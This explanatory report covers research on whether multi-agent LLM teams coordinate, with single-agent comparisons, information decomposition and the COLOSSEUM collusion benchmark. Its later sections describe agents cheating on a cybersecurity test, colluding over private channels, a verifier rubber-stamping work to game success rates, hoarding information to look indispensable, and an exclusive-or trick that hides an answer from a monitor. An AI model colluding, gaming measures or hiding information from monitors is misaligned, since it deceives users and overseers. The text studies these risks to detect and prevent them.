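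*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the company's database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi capped the tokens the team could write in each conversation at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

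The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. On average, it scored about 30 points lower. The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, one of these teams matched the single agent's score but wrote 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower.

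About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The division of labour also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, although preventing them was a main reason for having an adviser. However, the team's design was an important weakness of the experiment, and a better-designed team might lose less. The orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools, and when ordered to change data, the database agent did so exactly as instructed only a quarter of the time.

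The tie also became a 10-point gain when a different model played the customer. The difference between the two results could be due to chance, but a single test with one simulated customer could still mislead a developer about how much a team helps.

Yang and Shi designed another control to separate losses caused by teamwork from those caused by the team's routine. A single agent plans each step, reviews the plan and acts, within the team's budget. If it does as badly as the team, the extra planning is enough to explain the team's loss. If it does well, the likelier causes are the division of work and the orchestrator's limited view of the tools.

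There is also a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well at equal budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem about what happens when someone summarises information. Let Y be the right answer, X the material that a subagent reads and M the message it writes from that material. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

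Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The inequality means that a subagent's summary can lose information about the answer but cannot add any that wasn't in the material. An agent that reads all the material itself avoids this loss.

In experiments with three model families, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required several steps of reasoning. But the theoretical argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. With a very long set of documents, a good summary may be more useful to a model than the originals.

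### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A control can show that a team needs its messages or its members, but not how the members' contributions fit together. To measure that, Riedl and Rosas recommend a mathematical method, partial information decomposition, in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). They argue that researchers use "synergy" to mean several different things, from a higher score to a division of labour, and so cannot compare or properly dispute each other's claims.

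The method divides what two agents' behaviour reveals about an outcome into three kinds of information. Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. If X₁ and X₂ are the agents' outputs and Y is the outcome, then

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to agent 1

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to agent 2

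I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

A researcher can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so the method needs another rule. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The synergistic part is then the information the pair gives about Y beyond what its more informative member gives alone.

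Two examples with one-bit outputs show the extremes. In the first, each agent flips a fair coin and writes 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one bit has a 50% chance of guessing the outcome, but someone who sees both knows it. In the second example, both agents copy the outcome, so either bit is enough to know it. In the last row of the table, the team has one strong member: the first agent copies the outcome and the second flips a coin.

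| | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both copy the outcome | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 copies it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three pairs gives exactly one bit of information about the outcome, so the total alone can't distinguish them. Three verifiers that repeat the same judgement resemble the second row, and a team that relies on one good programmer resembles the third.

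The first row also shows that synergy can occur without coordination. The two agents flipped coins independently, and their outputs are synergistic only because the rule for the outcome combines them. To establish coordination, a researcher has to show that the agents' behaviour fits together better over time than chance or shared feedback would explain.

### A guessing game for ten agents

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to tell real coordination from a better score using a simple game. Each agent in a group names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages, see the others' guesses or find out the size of the group.

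If the target is 253 and ten agents all guess 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all then guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. Identical agents can alternate between these two guesses forever. They would win if three guessed 26 and seven stayed at 25, but no agent can tell the others which role to take.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 under each of three sets of instructions. The first, plain set explained the game and recommended halving the range of possible numbers after each guess. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third added both personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

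His main tests used the agents' current guesses to predict what would happen in the next round:

- The pair test measured how much synergistic information two agents' guesses contained about what both would guess next.
- The group test measured whether the group's error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did when he added up their separate contributions.
- The three-agent test measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, and whether the third agent added anything to the best pair.

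Agents that all get the feedback "too low" tend to raise their guesses together, which can look like coordination. Riedl therefore compared the results with several baselines. One swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the group's total but broke any lasting roles. Another shuffled blocks of rounds, which kept each round intact but disrupted the sequence. He also removed steady trends from the data and, in some checks, subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that halved the range each time and ignored one another.

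| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy in the pair test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Success rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

About a third of the groups showed synergy in the pair test, far more than the 5% expected by chance. The group test was less convincing, with only about 3.5% of groups passing it individually. The typical estimate was above zero under all three instructions and the combined result was highly significant, but a few extreme groups can have a large effect on the combined test.

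The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. It was the only one under which the agents' guesses were reliably connected to the group's next error. More of these groups also had lasting differences between their members, such as agents that usually guessed low. But a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so the effect was mostly shared alignment rather than a complicated arrangement among many agents.

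Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). The example with the target of 253 suggests why. If all ten agents respond to "too low" by adding one, they move in the same direction but overshoot. If they make different guesses but ignore the feedback, nothing steers the group toward the target. The group needs redundancy so that its members respond to the same goal, and synergy so that they respond in different ways.

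The link between synergy and success is also hard to measure, because groups that fail play more rounds and have more time to develop patterns. This can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy only in the first ten rounds, then adjusted for the 23% of groups that finished sooner.

The experiment shows that instructions can change how a group organises itself, but not that this makes the group more successful. Riedl estimated that thinking about others helped indirectly by increasing synergy, but the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. In repeats with four other models, groups with personas alone did better than groups that also had to think about others, except with Llama 3.1 70B. One of the four, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in reasoning loops about what the other agents might be doing.

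### Small games, short records and many agents

The guessing game creates a need for coordination that many real tasks don't have. A single agent that could name the total itself would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. Riedl chose the game to isolate coordination and did not try to show that a group beats one agent. He also notes that results from one game may not apply to other tasks.

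Short records are another problem, because random data can appear to contain information. If two agents guess at random for ten rounds and a researcher records each guess as high or low, then by a standard approximation their guesses will appear to contain about 0.65 bits of information about both agents' next guesses, although the true figure is zero. Riedl used corrections and shuffled data to remove this bias, but some results still depended on the method. When he recorded guesses at three levels instead of two, only the groups told to think about others passed the pair test against the simulated agents, but after he removed a steady trend, they were the only groups that failed it.

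The estimate of synergy also depends on the rule used to measure redundancy. Suppose the outcome consists of two bits and each agent knows a different one. Under the rule described above, this counts as one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, even though the agents know nothing in common and could work separately. Under another rule, it might count as two unique bits, which seems more natural. In the equations above, a higher estimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy by the same amount, although Riedl, who used the first rule to check his main results, calls it conservative about synergy. Applying the same rule to the shuffled data reduces the risk of overestimating synergy but doesn't remove it.

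A full decomposition is also impractical for six or more agents, because the number of terms grows too fast. Researchers therefore study pairs or groups of three and can miss arrangements that involve more agents. Ordinary teams are even harder to measure, because their agents write long messages instead of numbers and each job may provide only one outcome. The invoice company would have to repeat similar jobs many times before it could make an estimate.

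Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures are often more practical, and they value the decomposition mainly for specifying what those measures can and cannot distinguish. They also suggest testing a team on problems its members can't solve alone, where unique and redundant information should be close to zero. In a study of people working with AI, for example, participants improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself.

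The invoice company could similarly collect invoices that every agent misreads when working alone with the team's whole budget, then see whether the team reads them correctly. Each agent would need several attempts at each invoice, because otherwise the team's success might only show that another try helps. The company could use the result, and the test takes much less data than estimating bits.

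### Coordination towards the wrong goal

Agents can coordinate well on something the user does not want. The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages to cheat on a cybersecurity test were a real team by most definitions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether some members of a team work together at the expense of the rest.

They gave teams three kinds of shared task: assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents first discussed their plans, then made their choices. Because the researchers had written the scoring rules, they could calculate how much better each agent would have scored by changing only its own choice. This difference is the agent's regret. For a group of agents that may be colluding,

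coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition

Suppose two agents in a software team form a coalition and take the jobs that suit them best. Each could gain only one more point, while each of the other agents could gain four more. The coalition's advantage is the difference, three points. Luck can also produce an uneven result, so the researchers compared each team with one that had no private channel.

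In tests of 19 models, two agents in each team shared a private channel. Some pairs had ordinary instructions, while others were told to maximize their own combined reward. GPT-5.4 separately read the messages and rated signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

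The count of 11 in the first column is weak evidence for Nakamura and colleagues' claim that most models tend to collude without being told to. If the private channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of 19 would rise about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more is only about 1%, so the result for pairs told to favour themselves is much stronger evidence of an effect. Even a reliable increase would not prove that secrecy was the cause, because the private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate.

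The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Agents often planned to collude and then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They may have coordinated badly or had no way to carry out the plan. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies could usually achieve a hidden goal, while groups of department agents often could not. Pairs could also gain an advantage without saying anything the judge found suspicious.

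An auditor who reads only the messages would therefore accuse some agents that did no harm and miss others that did. The auditor can tell these cases apart by comparing messages with choices, as in a trace audit. The researchers also found that monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion. These safeguards are probably most useful for agents that control something the whole team needs.

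Measuring coalition advantage requires a known goal, a score for each agent and a list of suspected members, and most real teams have none of these. It also misses collusion that benefits the whole team at the user's expense. For example, if the invoice team's worker and verifier agreed to approve everything, no agent in the team would lose.

### If developers reward coordination

Even a good measure of coordination may become unreliable if a developer rewards agents for scoring well on it. This is another case of Goodhart's law, since agents could raise most of these measures without working together any better.

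Agreement is the easiest sign of coordination to fake. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) mentions consistent decisions among agents as one possible sign of coordination. But its list of threats includes a verifier that always accepts another agent's work to keep the team's success rate high, and such a verifier would get a perfect score for agreement.

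A measure based on removing members can instead be misled by an agent that makes itself indispensable. If an agent keeps a password or an important file location to itself, the team's score collapses when that agent is removed. Park's rule, which rewarded each agent for the difference it made, could encourage this in a team whose agents control what they share, making the team more fragile while raising its score for coordination.

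Agents could even fake a perfect synergy score. Suppose one agent has worked out the answer to a yes-or-no question and written it as a 1 or a 0. It gives a second agent a random bit to report, then reports the exclusive-or of that bit and the answer. Neither report reveals anything alone, but together they reveal the answer, so the pair scores one full bit of synergy even though the first agent did all the work. The trick also means that the answer is lost if either report fails to arrive, and that a monitor that reads only one report can't recover it.

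A developer can avoid much of this by using coordination measures to diagnose a team and leaving them out of its reward. The invoice team's reward would depend on how many real invoices the parser reads correctly. The developer could then occasionally shuffle the messages or replace a member, without telling the team, to find out whether the company still needs all five agents.
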